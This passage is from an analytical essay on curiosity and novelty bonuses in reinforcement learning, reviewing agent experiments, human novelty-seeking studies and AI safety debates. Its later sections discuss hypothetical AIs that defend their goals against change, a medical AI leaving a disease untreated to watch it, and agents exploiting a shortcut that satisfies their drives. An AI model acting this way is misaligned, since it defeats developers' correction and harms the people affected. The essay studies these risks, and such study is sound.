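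Parisi and colleagues next trained the agent on tasks, keeping the exploration policy as a fixed bias. The chance of each action depended on the sum of a trained task score and a frozen exploration score. If the exploration score is 2 higher for picking up a key than for walking on, the agent is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick it up until the task score counteracts the bias. The exploration bias is always present, though the task score can outweigh it. In most environments the agent started out nearly optimal. In the largest maze, the frozen policy had sometimes reached the goal, but none of the agents learned the task. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the untrained task score, whose random values disrupted the exploration policy. Adding an untrained part to a policy can therefore ruin a skill that the policy had kept without the bonus.

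### Separate modes for exploring

Other researchers avoid the problem by never using the bonus-trained policy for the task, as Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) do in *Never Give Up*.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give their agent an episodic bonus based on how far the current state is from those already visited in the episode. RND multiplies this bonus by up to five when the state is also new to training as a whole. Because the episodic part never fades, they expect the policy to always follow it in part, and warn that the exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off".

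Their solution is to train one network to play many policies, each with its own weight β on the bonus. The network receives β as an input, so the designer can turn exploration off by setting β to 0. The policy with β = 0 learns from task reward alone but uses the other policies' experience. The agent also has memory and receives its latest bonus as an input, so it can track novelty from its own history, as the argument above requires. But the design doesn't show what a policy with a positive β would do if the bonus stopped.

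In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar et al. (2021) gave an agent an exploring mode, which acts at random or follows an RND bonus, and an exploiting mode, which follows the task reward. In one version, the agent switches to exploring when its reward differs from what it predicted a few steps earlier. On seven Atari games, with three runs each, switching within an episode beat both choosing a mode for a whole episode and mixing in single exploratory steps. They measured the reported scores with the exploiting mode alone.

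The bonus can still affect an agent that only exploits. The network also learned to predict the RND bonus, even in runs that never explored, and this changed the purely exploiting agent's scores. Learning to predict the bonus presumably changed how the network represents the screen, without making the agent seek out new screens.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) and *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) use the two-policy arrangement described earlier, in which the task policy never receives a bonus. Neither tests what the exploring policy has learned to pursue.

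Recent work on language-model agents mostly varies the bonus during training. On a paint-mixing task, Liu and colleagues halved the bonus, doubled it, replaced it with RND, or removed it. The agents with a bonus all reached similar final scores, while the agent without one levelled off lower. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trains agents that read both images and text, found that resetting the curiosity bonus kept it from fading too early. A weight between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, and a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task. These results show how well the agents learned, but not what they would do in a new environment after the bonus ended.

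*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) looked more directly at learned preferences. In a grid world, one location made the agent curious about a target elsewhere. After 5,000 steps, the agent had a lasting preference for that location over the targets that satisfied its curiosity. Because the preference is for a particular familiar place, it resembles a habit more than a general interest in novelty. The reported results don't include a test with curiosity switched off.

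### A test that would separate the outcomes

A test would need new surroundings, no bonus, and useless novelty that reduces task reward. One could train an agent with an episodic bonus and a task in thousands of generated mazes, then freeze its weights and put it in new mazes where it can see the goal from the start. Each new maze would have a side room off the route whose contents can't help with the task. If the reward is 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps, as in Rentschler and Roberts's grid world, reaching a goal ten steps away earns 0.1, and a detour of ten extra steps halves that. The longest detour the agent takes shows how much task reward it will give up to visit the side room.

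A single visit would prove little, because an agent that explores as a means to an end may not know that the room is useless. It should meet such rooms repeatedly, without losing its memory, so that it can find out. In one version the room holds something different every time, and in the other it always holds the same thing.

| Learned behaviour | Room with new contents every time | Room with the same contents every time |
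|---|---|---|
| Habits | Keeps entering, if the room resembles places that used to pay | Keeps entering, for the same reason |
| Exploring as a means | Enters a few times, then stops | Enters a few times, then stops |
| Seeking novelty as an end | Keeps entering | Stops once the contents are familiar |

The room with changing contents resembles a noisy television, whose unpredictable images hold a curious agent's attention, except that the agent must give something up to enter the room. During training, a bonus keeps an agent in front of the television. This test has no bonus, so only a learned goal of seeking novelty could keep the agent in the room.

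The test needs several controls. Like the *CoinRun* baseline, an agent with the same network but trained without a bonus would show how often agents enter by accident. Comparing objects that were common in training but new in this episode with objects that were absent from training but already familiar in this episode would show which kind of novelty attracts the agent. If the agent normally receives its bonus as an input, the experimenters should run the test with and without that input, since the network might respond to a constant zero as if everything were familiar.

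The experimenters would also have to rule out that the agent is simply confused. Langosco and colleagues' method compares the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing some goal with the path's probability under a simple policy that pursues none. In their small grid world, this gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that was merely stuck. The method requires too much computation in large environments.

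None of the studies described here has run this test. Parisi and colleagues tested an agent in new surroundings with frozen weights and no bonus, but the agent lost no reward by seeking useless novelty. Langosco and colleagues measured a preference that reduced the agent's reward, but the preference was for keys, and the agent had never received a novelty bonus.

A second stage would continue training on the task reward alone and repeat the test at intervals. If entering the side room reduces the reward by half, the agent should soon learn to avoid it. If it reduces the reward by only 1%, the signal against it is weak compared with the noise in the updates, and a mild preference for novelty could last through much more training.

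## Whether AI systems would value novelty for its own sake

None of the experiments described so far shows an artificial agent giving up task reward for useless novelty after its novelty bonus has ended. People often do something like this when they finish crosswords, read about extinct animals or walk home through unfamiliar streets. Evolution selected their ancestors only for leaving descendants, but people now value novelty for its own sake.

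In *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (2019), Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust write that a strong preference for novelty appears in infancy and is common across the animal kingdom. It can also outweigh other needs. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea list experiments in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about a coming reward, and people risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

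The reward lost by choosing novelty is sometimes easy to calculate. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes a study by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that gave a reward 50% of the time or a new one that gave a reward 20% of the time. They chose the new one in more than 40% of trials, although their earlier experience favoured the familiar one. Each such choice lost them 0.3 of a reward on average, so at that rate they missed about a quarter of the rewards they would have received by always choosing the familiar option.

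The brain may process novelty partly as a reward. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports that the model that best fitted people's choices gave new options a higher starting value than familiar ones. This extra value correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, an area that also responds to reward. The extra value closely resembles a novelty bonus, but the correlation doesn't show whether people value novelty for itself.

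### The optimal-reward framework

Satinder Singh and colleagues asked which reward a learner should have if the goal is for it to do well by some other measure. Their optimal-reward framework has two levels. An inner learner changes its behaviour to increase whatever reward it receives. An outer search tries out different rewards, compares how well the learners do over their lifetimes, and keeps the reward that works best. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write the outer objective as

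J(η) = E[ G_life ]

where η stands for the settings of the reward function and G_life is the task reward that a learner collects over its whole lifetime. The average runs over random starting policies and over the tasks a learner might face. The inner learner never optimises J directly, just as an animal looks for food and mates without counting its descendants.

Suppose food lies in one of ten rooms and stays there throughout an animal's 100-day life. An animal that enjoys only eating has no reason to leave the first room and may never find the food. One that also enjoys unfamiliar rooms checks a new room each day, finds the food by the tenth day, and can eat on at least 91 days. An outer search that selects drives would therefore keep the second animal's, even if it scored animals only by meals. If the food were in the third room for every animal, a liking for that room would work better,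 and the search would not favor curiosity.

According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. In the example, the outer search selected both the enjoyment of food and the enjoyment of new rooms, but the enjoyment of food is more closely tied to survival.

Gruaz and colleagues tested how much the best drive depends on the environment. They simulated agents with six different drives in mazes where some rooms were easy to fall into, some had many exits, and some moved the agent partly at random. Agents seeking information gain were almost always best at discovering every state and at building an accurate model of the maze, while agents seeking novelty were best at spreading their visits evenly. The ranking of the drives changed with the maze's structure, but an agent that sought both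 novelty and information gain always came close to the best result. Explaining curiosity as the optimal product of evolution therefore requires specifying what it was for and what kind of environment it evolved in.

### A reward that learns when to stop paying for exploration

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through possible rewards, so they could only consider simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects. Zheng and colleagues used gradients instead. Their reward function is a neural network that takes the learner's whole lifetime so far as input, including earlier episodes, and outputs a reward at each step. In each lifetime, a new policy starts with random weights and learns by policy gradient from this reward alone.

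The policy's weights are a differentiable function of the rewards it received. The program can therefore calculate how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy, and adjust the network to increase the task reward collected over the lifetime. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the program differentiates through only a few and uses a value estimate for the rest.

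Zheng and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes but moved between lifetimes. The trained network rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, then for returning there. A count bonus and the intrinsic curiosity module also encouraged the agent to search, but they kept drawing it away from the goal after it had found it.

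Another world contained three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed only between lifetimes. A's value ranged from −1 to 1, B's was never above 0, and C's was never below 0. The learned reward penalised going to B from the start. It led the agent to try A and C in the first two episodes and then keep going to whichever was worth more. In a third version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward network began to penalise the agent for continuing to go to the object it had been choosing, which helped the agent adapt faster.

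These rewards contain something like curiosity, but only as much as the task requires. An outer search can therefore produce a drive for novelty that stops when exploration is over, even in tasks where exploration is essential. This can happen if the reward network can detect that exploration is over and the training tasks are similar enough for it to learn when to stop rewarding novelty.

The learned reward also worked for agents with reversed controls, agents with extra diagonal moves, and agents that learned by Q-learning instead of policy gradients. Policies carried over from earlier lifetimes did badly with the reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to aim for, while a policy captures how to act. They did not test what the policies would do after the reward stopped, so the experiment shows which drives a search can select but not whether the agents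 acquire those drives themselves.

### A searched drive and a shortcut

Metoyer searched for drives with a much simpler form. The agent has four needs, each between 0 and 1, which relate to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Every need starts at 0.5. An event reduces the corresponding need, and some needs grow back over time. With h_k for the size of need k and w_k for its weight, the total drive is

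V = Σ w_k h_k²

and the bonus at each step is the amount by which V falls. In the reward that the search eventually chose, the weight on picking things up is 0.632 and one pickup empties the need, so the first pickup in an episode pays 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. The need never grows back, so later pickups pay nothing.

The search had to set the weight of each need, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it returns. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates its guesses around the best results, tried 120 combinations, and a random search tried another 120. PPO agents trained with each combination on two small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Metoyer published the plan before any search result existed, then tested the chosen rewards on those two puzzles and on a third that the search had not used. The score is the average success rate over all of training, and a run counts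 as solved if success averages at least 90% near the end. Each cell in the table covers 20 runs.

| Reward added to the task | First training puzzle | Second training puzzle | New puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 (8 solved) | 0.003 (0 solved) | 0.004 (0 solved) |
| Episodic novelty | 0.603 (17 solved) | 0.006 (0 solved) | 0.064 (0 solved) |
| Drives from random search | 0.867 (20 solved) | 0.294 (3 solved) | 0.298 (0 solved) |
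| Drives from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20 solved) | 0.349 (8 solved) | 0.457 (4 solved) |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20 solved) | 0.073 (1 solved) | 0.768 (20 solved) |

The drives found by CMA-ES transferred to the new puzzle better than the other general-purpose rewards, but agents with these drives still solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. The hand-designed drives did better on that puzzle because Metoyer had built in the intermediate steps that mattered, picking up a key and opening the locked door. On the second training puzzle, the hand-designed drives responded to any pickup and any door or box, and they did much worse than the CMA-ES drives.

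Both searches put a positive weight on new views, so they kept a preference for novelty. The novelty bonus alone achieved very little on two of the three puzzles, which suggests that the reward for handling objects accounted for most of the success. The comparison is loose because the novelty bonus used alone also had a different form and a weight of only 0.001.

Metoyer then gave new agents an extra action that set all their needs to zero, and trained them on the first puzzle with the drives from CMA-ES. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. The new rate was lower than the rate with no bonus, although the runs without a bonus used different random seeds.

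Pressing the button at the first step gives the agent the drive's entire bonus, about 0.64. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening things then stay at zero, so the agent gets no bonus for handling the key or the door. The total bonus hardly changed, averaging 0.637 per episode with the button and 0.592 without it. The agents therefore probably failed mainly because the bonus no longer guided them towards the key, and much less because the button offered more reward than solving the puzzle.

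Near the end of training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from random play, so I would not call them obsessed with it. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a search selects drives for the environments it includes and does not select against shortcuts missing from them. Human curiosity likewise evolved without slot machines or endless video feeds.

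### Whether people seek novelty in noise

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy-television problem for human participants. Participants moved through a network of 58 images by clicking one of three disks under each image. Six images formed a path to a goal. Bad choices led to two trap images, and one choice on the fourth image led into a region of 50 images. There, two of the disks always led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

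Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had made two of them practically unreachable. Each participant therefore kept reaching the same goal, whose value was assigned at random.

The people whose goal paid 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one, and they spent the most time in the random region. They searched it for about as long in each later round, although it never led anywhere. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also went back into the region, even though there was nothing better to find. Being lost doesn't explain this, since at least 75% of participants correctly drew each link on the main path afterwards.

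Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the choices. The models sought novelty, surprise, information gain, or only the money. In the supplement to the paper, Modirshanechi and colleagues define the novelty of an image s as

−log[ (1 + C(s)) / (1 + |S| + ΣC) ]

where C(s) is the number of times the person has seen the image, |S| is the number of images known so far, and ΣC is the total number of viewings. The counts fade over time to allow for forgetting. If someone knows 20 images and has made 79 viewings, an unseen image has a novelty of −ln(1/100), or about 4.6, and one seen nine times has a novelty of −ln(10/100), or about 2.3.

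The novelty model fitted best, with information gain second. In the final round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. In an earlier experiment without random transitions, *Novelty is not surprise* also found that seeking novelty explained people's behaviour better than seeking surprise or uncertainty.

However, the novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say such models summarize the data and may not match what happens in people's minds. They also excluded four participants who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, assuming they weren't paying attention. Three of the four came from the 4-franc group, so the exclusion could have removed some of the strongest novelty-seekers. Exploring also took time but didn't reduce participants' pay, because the payment for each goal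 was the same however long they took.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a different view in cognitive science, that people care more about how quickly their uncertainty falls than about uncertainty itself. This resembles a learning-progress bonus, which gives no lasting reward for noise. Each view may be right in different situations. *Novelty is not surprise* suggests that people look for unvisited places when searching for a reward, but might seek out uncertainty if the task were to draw an accurate map.

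### Whether a capable AI needs a curiosity drive

Some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to value novelty for its own sake, and regard this as a danger. They argue that a reinforcement learner can't become competent in a complicated world without a drive towards the unfamiliar, at least early in training, so developers will add a curiosity term to the reward, as they already do for hard video games. If the trained system then pursues novelty as a goal, it will sometimes do so at the expense of things people care about. For example, a medical AI with such a goal might leave a rare disease untreated to see how it develops.

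The evidence that a drive for novelty can help is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary. Many animals evolved a taste for novelty, and Metoyer's agents learned almost nothing on two of the puzzles without some added drive. But in Taïga and colleagues' comparison, bonuses did not visibly help in several games considered hard to explore. In language-model training, bonuses improved scores in some experiments, but models trained without them also learned to reason.

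AI systems might also need curiosity less than animals do. Each animal starts with an untrained brain, has one life, and can't copy what others have learned directly into its own brain. Developers can copy a trained network, pool the experience of thousands of copies, and start from a huge record of what people have already discovered. Different copies can also try different strategies, so the group explores even if no single copy does.

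Developers already add novelty terms to training rewards, including those of language models, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on a prediction. But they can leave the term out of the reward for the model they keep, as in Exploration-Distillation. If this becomes the usual design, a novelty bonus could be essential to training even though the final model is never rewarded for novelty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an intelligent mind need not value novelty for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say a mind can get the benefits of curiosity by estimating the value of information. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a discoloured patch of ground hides something worth $1,000, and digging costs $5. Digging yields $10 on average, so an AI that wants only what is buried there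 should dig, but not if digging costs $20.

One objection is that the most valuable discoveries often come from investigating something for no particular reason. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that a capable mind could notice this pattern too. It could learn from past cases that odd sounds are usually worth checking and that odd patches of soil are worth checking only when that takes little effort, then set aside time for both. They add that human curiosity is not especially well tuned, since people often find myths about lightning more interesting than its physics.

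Rentschler and Roberts's lever experiment gives this view some support. The remaining objection concerns how an AI becomes capable in the first place. A mature planner can estimate the value of information, but an untrained policy in a world with sparse rewards has nothing to base the estimate on. Novelty bonuses address this problem. Researchers who expect a curiosity drive often accept that developers could switch it off once the system understands why it should investigate things. The disagreement is therefore mostly about training and its lasting effects on the system.

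### Whether the drive would become a lasting goal

The danger described above depends on whether rewarding a policy for novelty makes it want novelty, which neither Zheng and colleagues nor Metoyer tested. As the last section explained, a policy doesn't automatically adopt its reward as a goal. *What goals will AIs have?*, an online post about a hypothetical future AI system, lists several other goals the system might have: those in its developers' written instructions, scoring well in training, or things that merely went along with high scores. The post includes knowledge in this last group because it is useful for so many tasks. An AI could therefore come to value learning for its own sake even if its developers never rewarded it for novelty.

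Soares and Yudkowsky partly agree, writing that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information, though these would probably not resemble human curiosity. They also think that an AI without a taste for novelty would never choose to acquire one. Similarly, a person who opens car doors in order to drive somewhere has no reason to take a drug that makes opening them delightful, and the drug could make the person worse at getting to the shops.

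Soares and Yudkowsky also expect that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, unless it prefers to keep the drive. Another of their examples suggests why an AI might prefer that. An AI that wants only to make titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness, because the change would mean fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that values novelty for itself should refuse to give that up, because it would then see fewer new things. So an AI would probably drop curiosity that it has only as a habit or a tool, but defend curiosity that had become one of its goals.

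It therefore matters which kind a trained system has. Parisi and colleagues' test could not show this, because their agent gave up nothing by exploring. The human experiments come closer to measuring how much novelty is valued, since people gave up money or time for it. But they are poor evidence about neural networks trained by gradients. Evolution built human drives into the body, and they keep producing rewards throughout life, while a network receives no such signal once its training has ended.

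Another argument is that people often value rewards they generate themselves, such as the pleasure of understanding something, at least as much as food or money, so a general AI might come to prefer its intrinsic rewards to the ones its developers set. On this view, behaviour that seems to come from within might even be a sign of general intelligence. But producing an intrinsic reward doesn't require much intelligence, since a table of visit counts in a grid world can do it. The policy gradient also treats intrinsic rewards like any others, so calling a reward "intrinsic" doesn't make it more likely to become a goal.

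### Whether a curious AI would protect people

Some people think a curious AI would keep humans safe. Elon Musk argued in 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI, that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Schmidhuber, who proposed the first prediction-error bonuses, has similarly expected curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation.

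This hope depends on a stronger assumption than the warning does. The AI must value understanding for its own sake, and people must remain among the best available sources of it. Soares makes the usual reply that keeping people around would not be the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. An AI might learn more by using the same land, energy and computers in other ways, or it might learn what it wants to know about people from records and simulations.

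A bonus for surprise may favour a source of random noise over any living thing, while a bonus for learning progress shrinks as the agent comes to understand a subject. Suppose studying people gives a reward of 10 in the first year and half as much each year after that, while another use of the same resources gives a steady 1 a year. Studying people gives the larger reward for four years, but only 0.625 in the fifth. Human societies keep changing, so the real reward would fall more slowly, but that does not mean it would stay above every alternative.

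Being interesting to an AI would also protect people poorly, just as mice don't benefit from being interesting to scientists. A curious AI could learn a great deal by putting people in situations they would never agree to, much as the medical AI in the earlier example could learn from an untreated patient. Metoyer's experiment raises the smaller concern that an agent that can satisfy a drive through a shortcut may stop doing what the designer wanted the drive to encourage.

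To protect people, the AI would have to be interested in people who are alive, free and unharmed, which is much more specific than an interest in novelty. A novelty bonus does not distinguish a person who is flourishing from one who is suffering in an unfamiliar way. If developers could reliably train an AI to make that distinction and care about it, they could train it to care about people without relying on its curiosity.
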